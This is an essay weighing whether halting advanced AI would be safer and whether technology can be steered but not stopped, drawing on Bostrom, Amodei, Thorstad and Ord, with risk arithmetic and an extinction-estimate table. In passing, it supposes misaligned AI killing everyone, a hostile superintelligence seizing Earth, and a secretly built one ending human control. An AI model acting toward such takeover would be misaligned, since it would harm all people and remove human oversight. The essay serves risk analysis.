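# Is a World Without Advanced AI Safer, and Can Technology Be Steered but Not Stopped?

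## The two claims and what each would have to show

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work and can plan and act on its own. Superintelligence is a far stronger form of it. People who favour building such systems often make two claims together. The first is that a future without advanced AI would still be unsafe, because nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers would remain and AI might reduce them. The second, the steering thesis, is that nobody can halt technological progress, so people can only choose its direction. If both are true, a halt (an end to the development of more capable AI everywhere) would be undesirable as well as impossible, and the remaining question is which AI to build and in what order.

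People usually state both claims loosely. "Not safe" doesn't specify how safety is measured or what the alternative is, and "cannot" may mean anything from a law of history to a complaint about cost.

### Where the claims come from

The present debate goes back to April 2000, when Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) endangered the human species. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic answer: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", as Singularity Weblog quotes him, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy wanted to stop particular lines of research and let the rest continue.

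In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) replied that technological prophets have tunnel vision, and that the future looks unavoidable largely because they leave society out. Joy later took a milder position. In a talk excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower risk*, he said, "We can't pick the future, but we can steer the future." By steering he meant policy, including the use of markets, and he said in the same talk that more technology could not solve the problem of managing technology.

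The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the two claims together in *Existential Risks* (2002). He held that it is "probably impossible" to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that superintelligence is worth having early because it would reduce other risks. He thought it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive self-replicating devices and the defences against them. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he generalized the idea that technology will come anyway into the technological completion conjecture, which he repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

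The best-known recent version comes from Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), called the progress of AI "inexorable" but thought people could change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of the rollout. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", he wrote. The steering he mainly had in mind was interpretability, research that tries to understand the inner workings of AI models, which he wanted to mature before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. (His essays of 2026 go further towards deliberate pacing.)

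### Why neither claim supports the other

Whether an event would be bad is a separate question from whether it can be avoided. In 2000, Joy thought that humanity should give up the dangerous technologies and that it could. In 2002, Bostrom disagreed on both points about superintelligence, whose dangers he expected humanity to face "at some point no matter what".

There are examples of the mixed positions too. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, comes close to holding that delaying AI is safer but preventing it is impossible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, and wants to delay it to 2040. *Existential Risks* describes a scenario in which stopping works but is still a mistake. A misguided world government, made stable by advanced surveillance or mind control, permanently halts development,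 an outcome Bostrom counts as a disaster.

By 2014, Bostrom still believed that AI would come but had largely dropped the belief that it should come soon. He still stated the completion conjecture that year. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on his book, he judged the danger of waiting to be low compared with the danger of AI itself, and therefore found fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

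Each claim needs its own evidence. A record of how rarely societies abandon an invention helps show whether anyone can stop AI, but not whether a world with AI would be safer. Estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war are relevant to safety, but not to whether AI can be stopped. The claims are still connected, because if nobody can prevent advanced AI, the only question left from the first claim is whether it would be safer for it to arrive sooner or later.

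People who make the first claim also tend to skip a step. Even if a world without advanced AI is unsafe, a world with it may be no safer, because AI brings dangers of its own. To justify building it, they would have to show that building it is safer than a specific alternative.

### Without AI, compared with what?

At least four alternatives go under the name of a world without advanced AI:

- Nobody ever builds it, while other technologies, biotechnology among them, keep advancing. This is different from stagnation, in which humanity survives but stops gaining important new technological abilities of any kind.
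- Developers freeze AI at the level of late 2026.
- Advanced AI arrives about ten years later than it otherwise would.
- It arrives a century later.

A freeze would end the training of more capable models but leave today's models in use, so it would not bring back a world without AI. Companies would go on selling access to their models, people who had downloaded openly released models would keep their copies, and engineers would go on finding new uses for both. Whatever present systems contribute to cyber-attacks or drug research would continue. Anyone who recommends a freeze as safe therefore has to count the dangers of existing models against it, while critics who say it would throw away AI's help against disease have to subtract from that loss the help existing models already give.

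A delay of ten years and a delay of a century raise different problems. The longer one would have to last through several generations of governments, and nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended. The AI Futures Project's date of 2040 is fourteen years after the proposal, so an argument that a permanent ban would fail, or would deprive humanity of its future, does not apply to the proposal.

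The value of a short delay depends on what people would do with the time. In April 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, although Anthropic's own goal was to detect most model problems by 2027. He also thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those numbers, reliable interpretability might come three to nine years after the AI it is meant to inspect. A two-year delay would cover only part of that gap, while ten years would cover all of it. These are one company head's guesses, and a delay helps only if safety research continues while the development of more capable models waits, which would have to be deliberately arranged when the same firms do both.

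### Three meanings of "safer"

In the narrowest sense, a safer future is one with a lower chance of human extinction. In a broader sense, it is one with a lower chance of existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and anything else that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth (Bostrom, 2009). A tyranny that could never be overthrown would count even if it left billions of people alive. The permanent absence of advanced AI might also count, if a good part of humanity's potential depends on such AI.

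"Safer" can also mean longer lives for people now alive. This measure fits a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by its effect on people who exist now, whereas an impersonal view counts all the lives the outcome contains, including those of people not yet conceived. The choice between these views matters a great deal when judging delay. Old age and disease will kill almost everyone now living within a century unless medicine improves enormously, so anyone who hopes AI will bring that improvement has a reason to accept some danger in exchange for speed. *Superintelligence 27* concludes that the person-affecting view favours speed.

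Bostrom raised the problem in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He wrote that if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world in eighty years' time would be a major existential risk, unless there was a breakthrough in life extension or cryonics (freezing the dead in hope of later revival) became widely used. He called the "if" loaded and left it unresolved, and he did not publish a paper that models the timing question formally until 2026.

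The measures can diverge widely. A century's delay, for example, might lower the chance of extinction and give institutions time to prevent a lasting tyranny, but nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended.

### Background risk and transition risk

A family in a house with faulty wiring faces a background risk, because each year brings some chance of a fire and the total chance grows the longer they stay. Surgery carries a transition risk, which the patient faces once. Delaying the operation by a month doesn't by itself increase that risk, and may reduce it if the surgeon uses the month to practise. Bostrom calls these two kinds of risk state risk and step risk. For humanity, the yearly chance of nuclear war is a background risk, and building the first superintelligence would be a transition risk.

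The arithmetic of background risk is simple when the hazard rate (the chance per year of the disaster, given that it hasn't happened yet) stays constant. If that rate is $h$, the chance of at least one disaster in $T$ years is

$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

A hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century.

Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence at once would carry a 10% transition risk, and that success would end the background risk altogether. Waiting ten years then improves humanity's chances if the extra time lowers the transition risk to below about 9.1%, which seems a modest reduction. Waiting a century improves them only if the transition risk falls below about 0.5%. These assumptions favour building, since a successful superintelligence might leave some background risk in place or even add to it. But the example shows why someone can consistently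 favour a ten-year delay and oppose a hundred-year one.

A constant hazard rate is the strongest objection to permanently abstaining from advanced AI, because any constant rate above zero makes disaster nearly certain over a long enough time. But arms control, better vaccines and stable governments could lower the rate, and if it fell fast enough, humanity could live with it indefinitely. A defender of the first claim has to argue that the hazard rate will stay high without AI, that AI would lower it, and that the reduction is worth the transition risk. An estimate of today's hazard rate supports only a small part of that argument.

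### The completion conjecture and its "if" clause

The usual theoretical support for the steering thesis is the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom states it as a conditional: "If scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease ..."

The conjecture is a prediction about what happens if research and development continue, so it cannot by itself establish that nobody can halt progress. That conclusion needs the further premise that research and development will never effectively cease, which requires its own evidence. Bostrom notes that one could accept the conjecture and still think its "if" clause is false. In *Existential Risks* he had already written that economic and technological progress may be less inevitable than it appears, since in many places it has stood still or gone backwards for long periods.

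A ban that covered only AI would still satisfy the conjecture's condition, because work on chips, mathematics and neuroscience would continue. If the conjecture is true, somebody would eventually develop advanced AI anyway, either by an indirect route or because general advances had made the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort" would succeed. The conjecture therefore counts against selective relinquishment of the kind Joy proposed, but not against a complete end to research, which hardly anyone wants.

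The conjecture also sets no date. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an example in *Differential Technology Development*. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and builders had completed most of it by 1991, although the machining of Babbage's own day would probably have been good enough. The case fits the conjecture despite a delay of more than a century and a half.

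Bostrom also says explicitly that humanity may not use a capability it obtains. Sandberg reads the conjecture even more weakly, as a claim about whether an advanced civilisation could achieve a capability if it needed or wanted to. On that reading, a civilisation that knew how to build superintelligence but chose not to would not be a counterexample. Some summaries make the conjecture broader than Bostrom did. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture*, for example, extends it to every capability the laws of physics allow, whereas Bostrom restricted it to important basic ones.

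The conjecture could also be false. Some possible technology might be too hard to develop even with unlimited effort, or people might never develop one that they could have. Bostrom presents the conjecture as plausible but says it may have exceptions, and an opponent of advanced AI is asking for only one permanent exception.

### Steering includes braking

Because bans are difficult, Bostrom proposed a strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002) that he called differential technological development. It means "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to "accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially those that reduce the hazards other technologies pose. For biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

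Steering aims to change the relative timing of technologies, which can be done by delaying some as well as by speeding up others. If a weapon is due in 2035 and a defence against it in 2040, bringing the defence forward by five years closes the gap, and so does holding the weapon back by five. Popular versions tend to leave out delay and treat steering as building good things faster. Sandberg includes both in his definition, though he thinks acceleration deserves more investigation because controls have such a mixed record.

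In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the same reasoning against scientists' common complaint that cutting funds for a risky field is futile because somebody else will do the work. *Differential technological development* (2020), a forum summary, reproduces his answer that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funders and governments can affect all three even if the technology is certain to come. He also noted that the same scientists almost never call an increase in their funding futile, though the argument would apply equally.

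Once steering includes delay, "steered but not stopped" is a claim about degree. Anyone who can delay a dangerous line of research for five years has some power to stop it, and the dispute is over how much. Amodei himself describes a form of delay. He argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability right before going on to the most powerful systems.

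A harder problem is deciding which technologies go on which list. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) discusses several that informed people classify in opposite ways. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country behind it may feel freer to strike first. Superintelligence is the most awkward case. Bostrom put it among the technologies to speed up in 2002, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would agree, and points out that it makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. He also finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will prove essential. The steering thesis therefore can't guide decisions about advanced AI until the first claim is settled, because steering means building AI sooner if it would lower the total danger and holding it back if it would raise it.

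### Four versions of "cannot be stopped"

The strongest version of the claim that technology can't be stopped is that nobody can prevent advanced AI forever. It requires both the completion conjecture and its "if" clause to be true over an unlimited future. No record of successful restraint could refute it, since a believer can always reply that advanced AI may still be built later. It is also of little use for policy, because it is compatible with a delay of a hundred years.

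A second version is that no halt would last long. This is a factual claim, which history can test once someone specifies what counts as long. Bostrom's reasons for pessimism in *Existential Risks* depended on a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and on technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI doesn't fit the last condition well, since training it takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Nielsen mentions that one company, ASML, has a de facto monopoly on the advanced machines that print chip patterns, and guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to replicate its advantage. Sandberg concludes from past cases that bans work better when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible. But Nielsen also observes that small teams can often outperform a leading AI system a few years after its release. If that continues,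 a halt would get harder to enforce the longer it went on.

People also say that AI cannot be stopped when they mean that no single country or firm can stop it. *Existential Risks* asks what the world gains if most countries outlaw a destructive form of nanotechnology and a few less scrupulous ones press on. Bostrom's 2014 book gives the clearest example of this reasoning, which *Differential technological development* reproduces. A technology brings a small benefit B to its inventors and the country that sponsors them, but imposes a larger total harm H on everybody, including them. A country that expects others to develop the technology anyway would give up B by abstaining and still suffer H, so even a fairly altruistic country may go ahead. If all the countries abstained together, they would avoid H. The argument is a good reason not to rely on unilateral restraint, but it doesn't show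 that joint restraint must fail. If anything, it shows what countries would gain from an agreement.

Amodei's claim that AI is a bus that can be steered but not stopped seems to rest on competition. He expected that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, their rivalry would make any slowdown "essentially impossible", whereas a clear lead would leave room for one. Governments can change that competition, at least in principle.

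In the last version, a halt is possible but would demand too much. For his nanotechnology case, Bostrom envisaged thorough monitoring, pressure on countries that refused to join and, if persuasion failed, force. Many people would reject such measures for AI, and their judgement is partly about values, so no study of past inventions can confirm or refute it. How much a halt would demand also depends on how tight the ban has to be. Bostrom had in mind technologies where a single breach could be terminal. Nielsen thinks this leads him to undervalue partial measures. People have good reason to fit locks on their houses even though locks won't stop a determined burglar. A leaky ban on advanced AI might provide ten useful years without demanding too much, but it would be a poor permanent defence if the first superintelligence built in secret could end human control for good.

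## The argument that never building AI would itself be a catastrophe

One version of the first claim doesn't depend on nuclear war, pandemics or any other particular danger. It holds that a world that never built advanced AI would be a catastrophe even if everyone in it lived in peace, because humanity would never become what it could have become. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, makes this case. Its author writes for longtermists, who believe that future people matter morally, that there could be astronomically many of them, and that people today can influence how the long-run future goes. The argument has five steps:

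1. The future could hold vast value, most of it in a civilisation that has mastered biology and settled other star systems.
2. Humans are very unlikely to develop the technologies for such a future without advanced AI.
3. If nobody ever builds advanced AI, humanity will therefore stagnate permanently.
4. Permanent stagnation loses almost all the possible value, and so does extinction.
5. Never building advanced AI would therefore be a loss on the scale of extinction.

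The fourth step relies on a broad definition of existential catastrophe, which the author takes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's definition covers both extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. (Thorstad's 2023 paper *High risk, low reward* credits nearly the same words to a 2013 paper by Bostrom.) Human survival without any possibility of advancing would therefore qualify, provided that condition really is permanent.

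### The comparison in numbers

The essay compares three outcomes. In the first, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) kills everybody this century, and the value of the future is zero. In the second, humanity stagnates because people are too afraid of AI to build it. They live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes them out, and they realise perhaps a billionth of what was possible. In the third, humanity succeeds and realises half of what was possible. On these figures, the gap between stagnation and success is 500 million times as large as the gap between extinction and stagnation.

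The fraction achieved under stagnation may be even smaller than a billionth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about $10^{13}$ stars and could support ten billion biological humans around each. Earth's current population is less than a ten-trillionth of that total, even before counting the billions of years a spacefaring civilisation might last.

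But the same numbers would justify almost any gamble. If building AI carries a probability $p$ of extinction and otherwise leads to success, its expected value is $0.5(1-p)$, while that of permanent abstention is $10^{-9}$. Building therefore has the higher expected value even when $p$ is 99.9999%. The essay calls the risk from misaligned AI great and doesn't recommend any such gamble, but its comparison doesn't rule one out.

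What would rule it out is a reasonable chance of success by another route. Let $q$ be the probability that a humanity which abstains now still reaches the same future, either without AI or by building it later. Abstention is then worth about $0.5q$, and building now is better only if

$$1-p>q.$$

With a 10% risk of extinction, building AI is better than abstaining if $q$ is 50% and worse if $q$ is 95%. The billionth no longer affects the comparison. The argument therefore depends on $q$ being very small, which is the claim in the second and third steps.

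### Is AI necessary, or only faster?

In the Forum essay, the author first states the second step strongly, describing a future without advanced AI as "one of perpetual technological stagnation". Later, the author claims only that a flourishing long-term future without AI is so unlikely that it is practically infeasible.

Some of the supporting reasons are about speed rather than necessity. AI could accelerate scientific projects that might otherwise take "millennia of cumulative effort", but the stagnation scenario gives humanity 100,000 years, which is enough time to complete such projects without it. Interstellar settlement is a better argument for necessity. A probe several light years away can't wait for instructions from Earth, so it would have to plan for itself, and the author counts any system with planning ability and strategic awareness as advanced AI. That makes AI necessary for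 settling other star systems, though not for a long and improving life on Earth.

The argument requires a reason why slow progress would stop altogether. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes one in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, he argues that innovation keeps getting harder, while fertility falls as countries grow richer. If each advance takes more researchers than the last and the supply of researchers stops growing, progress slows towards zero. AI could replace the missing researchers.

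Falling fertility is a serious reason to expect a slowdown in this century or the next. It is a much weaker guide to the next thousand centuries, over which birth rates, education and the share of people doing research could all change many times. Thorstad also cites projections of a shrinking population as a reason to doubt the argument's first step, that humanity will expand through space and multiply. Anyone who uses those projections to predict stagnation has to explain why AI would reverse them, or else assume, as one of Bostrom's estimates does, that most future people will be computer simulations.

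### How permanent would stagnation be?

A generation that decides against advanced AI can't bind the next one. Suppose each century brings only a 1% chance that somebody abandons the ban and builds advanced AI. The ban then has about a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000 years, so in practice it is a long delay.

It is hard to argue both that never building AI would be a catastrophe and that technology can be steered but not stopped. If nobody can halt technology, somebody will build AI eventually, so abstention can't cause permanent stagnation. The argument from stagnation works only if a ban could last more or less forever. Someone could reply that a permanent ban would be terrible if it were possible, but that gives little reason to oppose the bans that anyone could achieve.

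A more modest point in the Forum essay is that a pause raises the probability of stagnation. A temporary moratorium might last longer than needed if institutions grew up around it and no government wanted to be the first to lift it. Later builders might also do worse than present ones, perhaps because they worked in secret. Here $q$ is the chance that humanity survives until a later attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt goes well, so it isn't close to 1 just because bans tend to fail.

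### Why Bostrom's argument favours delay but not abstention

*Astronomical Waste* begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when technological development is delayed. If advanced technology could fill the Virgo Supercluster with simulated minds, each second of delay would forgo about $10^{29}$ lives. With only biological humans, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second. A utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible would therefore seem to have no more urgent task than speeding up technology.

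Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. A simplified version of his reasoning takes $T$ as the number of years for which a civilisation could use the galaxies' resources, $D$ as the delay before it starts, and $P$ as the probability that it ever starts. If value builds up evenly over time, the expected share of the possible value is

$$V=P\left(1-\frac{D}{T}\right).$$

Galaxies last for billions of years. If $T$ is one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the value, and a delay of ten years loses one part in a hundred million. Bostrom therefore argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He said utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

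Never building AI means setting $D$ equal to $T$, which makes the value zero however safe humanity was in the meantime. So a longtermist can consistently support a pause of a hundred years, or even ten thousand, and still regard a permanent ban as a disaster. The Forum essay is right about the permanent ban, but by the same calculation, the time lost during a moratorium is a tiny loss.

The larger harm from waiting is that $P$, the chance of survival, may fall in the meantime. If the background risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would lower $P$ by nearly one percentage point, a loss about a million times as large as the loss from the lost time. The longtermist case against a long delay therefore has to rest on the dangers people would face during it.

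### Would stagnation prolong a dangerous period?

According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, MacAskill regards technological stagnation as terrifying. A society that stops advancing may stop at a bad moment, after inventing ways to destroy itself but before inventing the defences. If biology came to a standstill when a small laboratory could already make a new pandemic virus but nobody could produce a vaccine in less than a year, people would face that danger every year until progress resumed.

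The length of such a period matters a great deal if the danger is high. Thorstad uses an illustrative 20% risk of existential catastrophe per century. At that rate, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and almost no chance of surviving fifty. If AI could end the danger within two centuries and stagnation would stretch it to ten, stagnation would lower the chance of survival by 53 percentage points.

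This assumes that technological progress eventually makes the world safe, and Thorstad doubts it. He starts with a simple model in which each century of human life has the value $v$ and carries a constant risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is

$$v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The whole future is worth only four centuries like the present one if $r$ is 20%, but nearly a thousand if $r$ is 0.1%. People who think existential risk is high therefore can't also assume that the future is vast, unless they expect the risk to fall sharply. Thorstad calls this expectation the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

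Even a sharp fall in risk is enough only if it comes soon. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth sixteen times the value of the present century if the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% a century, but only a tenth of the present century's value if the period lasts fifty centuries.

He examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall, and finds none of them sufficient:

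- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will mature, but Thorstad finds few details about how. Greater unity would help less than people might think. Two countries, India and China, already contain over 15% of the world's population each, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either of them does. He sees no reason for that to cut risk by the factor of hundreds or thousands that the hypothesis needs.
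- **Wealth.** In a 2020 economic model, Leopold Aschenbrenner showed that rich societies would shift enough resources from consumption to safety to drive risk towards zero, if they allocated resources optimally. Thorstad objects that technology causes most of the feared risks, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. Nor do governments allocate resources optimally, since each would prefer others to pay for global safety.
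- **Space settlement.** Colonies would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the risk that worries people like Ord. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could presumably reach Mars.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, also suspects that humanity will need "a real game-changer" to survive in the long run. AI is an obvious candidate, but Thorstad sets it aside. In a footnote, he mentions the argument that AI could end the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risk, but says the questions it raises are too large for his paper. Thorstad's doubts therefore count against the idea that humanity would become safe without AI if it just kept growing, which somewhat helps the case for AI. But they also mean that defenders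 of that case can't simply assume that more technology eventually brings less danger. They have to show that AI in particular would reduce the risk by a very large factor.

MacAskill's argument is also about stagnation in general. A world that banned advanced AI but continued other research could still improve its defences. It might develop better vaccines, but also better ways of making viruses.

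### Four ways for a world to lack AI

The danger that remains in a world without AI depends on why AI was never built, but *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* does not distinguish deliberate from accidental causes. Four causes seem possible: engineers fail to build it, civilisation collapses first, states agree not to build it, or some power stops everyone from building it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves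 the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy everything if they could. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

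If advanced AI proves too hard to build, the semi-anarchic condition continues. Researchers keep making discoveries in biology and other fields that could prove dangerous, states remain rivals, and nobody gains new powers of enforcement. Today's dangers are therefore a fair starting point for judging this world. But this scenario can't count against a decision to pause AI development, because no policy caused the failure to build it.

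After a collapse, the absence of AI would be one of the smaller losses. Survivors might lack the means to engineer a virus, though Bostrom points out that existing nuclear weapons could outlast the ability to make new ones. If civilisation recovered, AI research could restart. The collapse would cause both the deaths and the absence of AI, so the deaths should not be counted as a harm of lacking AI.

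A voluntary treaty would change the world in a different way. Bostrom notes that both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war threatened them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. States that had agreed to ban advanced AI, inspected one another and kept the agreement for generations would have done something harder than anything in that record. They would probably be better than present states at avoiding war and controlling biological weapons, so it would be a mistake to assume they would face the same risks as today. This benefit isn't guaranteed, because an agreement might work for AI only because large computing centres are easy to inspect, and states might learn nothing from it about policing small laboratories. Willing states could also lift a treaty more easily than other kinds of ban, which makes permanent stagnation less likely.

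Worldwide coercion might suppress war between states as well, but with much worse drawbacks. Bostrom says that one dominant superpower could in theory supply the necessary control. He sketches a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and he calculates that it would cost about \$140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. But he says a captured world government could be "game over for political progress", since it might never permit any experiment that showed a better way. Even building such a system and leaving it switched off creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Enforcing an AI ban this way would also require AI to interpret the recordings, and the enforcers would be well placed to build a more capable version for themselves.

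Of the two deliberate routes, coercion is therefore more likely to make stagnation permanent than a ban that free states could revoke. It is also more frightening, and it would be a catastrophe chiefly because of the tyranny. Bostrom says that stopping all technological development would amount to an existential catastrophe, "permanent stagnation", but that giving up particularly dangerous lines of research can make sense. His general remedies for a vulnerable world are preventive policing and global governance. AI might help with both, but the vulnerable world hypothesis gives no reason to think that building superintelligence is the only way to get them.

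### If the impersonal view is wrong

Everything from the billionth to the ten-million-year delay relies on the impersonal view, which counts potential people. Someone who rejects that view can agree that a humanity confined to Earth would forgo trillions of lives and still deny that this is a catastrophe, because nobody would exist to miss those lives. Extinction would still be terrible, since it would kill everyone alive and, as Thorstad notes in describing the usual reasons for fearing it, end all art, science and culture. A stagnant humanity would keep all of these, so on this view extinction is far worse than stagnation, and the fourth step of the argument fails.

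A person-affecting view can still favour building AI, because if technology could give living people vastly longer and better lives, they would lose a great deal by dying before it arrived. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will survive to benefit from space settlement. Extinction would then take about forty years of life from each existing person, a loss he compares to world poverty and disease. But he thinks it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension, or something equally transformative, below about 1%.

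For a person with forty years left, no risk of extinction is worth accepting if AI would neither lengthen nor improve their life. If success would give them four hundred years, building AI at once gives a longer expected life than never building it, as long as the risk of extinction is below 90%. The case for building AI then depends on what medicine could achieve and on whether people value a tenfold longer life ten times as much, not on the number of habitable stars. It also depends on AI being the only likely source of the breakthrough, because a world without advanced AI might still learn to slow ageing.

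The two views also differ on delay. On the impersonal view, waiting a century would lose about a ten-millionth of the future's value, plus whatever background risk accumulates. For people now alive, waiting a century is almost the same as never building AI. If AI would lengthen their lives, they would have good reason to oppose a hundred-year moratorium that a longtermist could readily accept.

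## Estimates of the risk that remains without AI

The case against a long delay is much stronger if the risk during the delay is one in ten per century than if it is one in a thousand. Researchers can use how long humanity has survived to infer an upper limit on the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are too new for this method, so estimates of their risk are judgements.

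### What humanity's survival shows about natural risk

Nobody can measure the rate of human extinction directly, because it has never happened. Adding up the known natural hazards would leave out any that scientists haven't discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, got round both problems by working from the age of the species. They assumed that natural causes bring a constant yearly rate of extinction, $\mu$. The probability of surviving for at least $t$ years is then

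$$P(T\ge t)=e^{-\mu t}.$$

*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If the extinction rate were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be $e^{-200}$, which is effectively zero. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would be 10%, and at 1 in 14,000 about one in a million. The paper therefore concludes with modest confidence that the rate is below 1 in 87,000, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the first bound to 1 in 870,000. If the rate has varied, the bounds apply to its average.

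Over a century, the three bounds come to about 0.1%, 0.7% and 0.01%. They are ceilings, and the true figure could be much lower.

This calculation may be biased, because only survivors can do it. If a species needs a long time to produce scientists, any scientists it produces will find a long record of survival, however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias with four models of how a species becomes able to study its own history. In the simplest, the ability arrives by chance in a single step. Even if that step is extremely improbable, the bound loosens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, because in a very dangerous world the few lineages that gained the ability would have done so early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the few observers who emerged would look back on about 1,000 years of survival,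 not 200,000.

The bias becomes severe only if the process takes a nearly fixed time. For example, if it always took 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of the record would be informative. The paper calls this implausible because biological and cultural change both involve chance. It also notes that people in parts of Africa were making artwork and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia. This seems a good reply, although it is an argument about which histories are plausible, not a measurement.

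Evidence from other species is less exposed to the same bias, and it is consistent with the bounds. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions come closest to being an exception. One estimate is that they happen about every 17,000 years, but humans survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

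If nature were the only threat to a world without advanced AI, an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year would give humanity an 89% chance of surviving another 100,000 years, the length of the stagnation scenario. But the bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. The paper illustrates the difference with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the most cautious natural bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusual year, but the fossil record cannot rule out risks of that size from modern weapons.

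### Ord's table

The most widely used judgements come from Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives his best guess at the chance that each of a range of causes would bring about an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Aird collected most of these guesses in a database the year the book came out, alongside estimates from other sources. Two of the other sources cover several causes: the medians from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, and a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong. A dash in the table below means that the database has no matching entry.

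| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 2008 conference: extinction by 2100 | Pamlin and Armstrong: extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 0–10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | – | – |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 2% | 5% (nanotechnology weapons only) | 0.01% (nanotechnology only) |
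| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | 0.01% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | – | 0.00003% |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | – | 0.00013% |
| All causes | about 1 in 6 | 19% | – |

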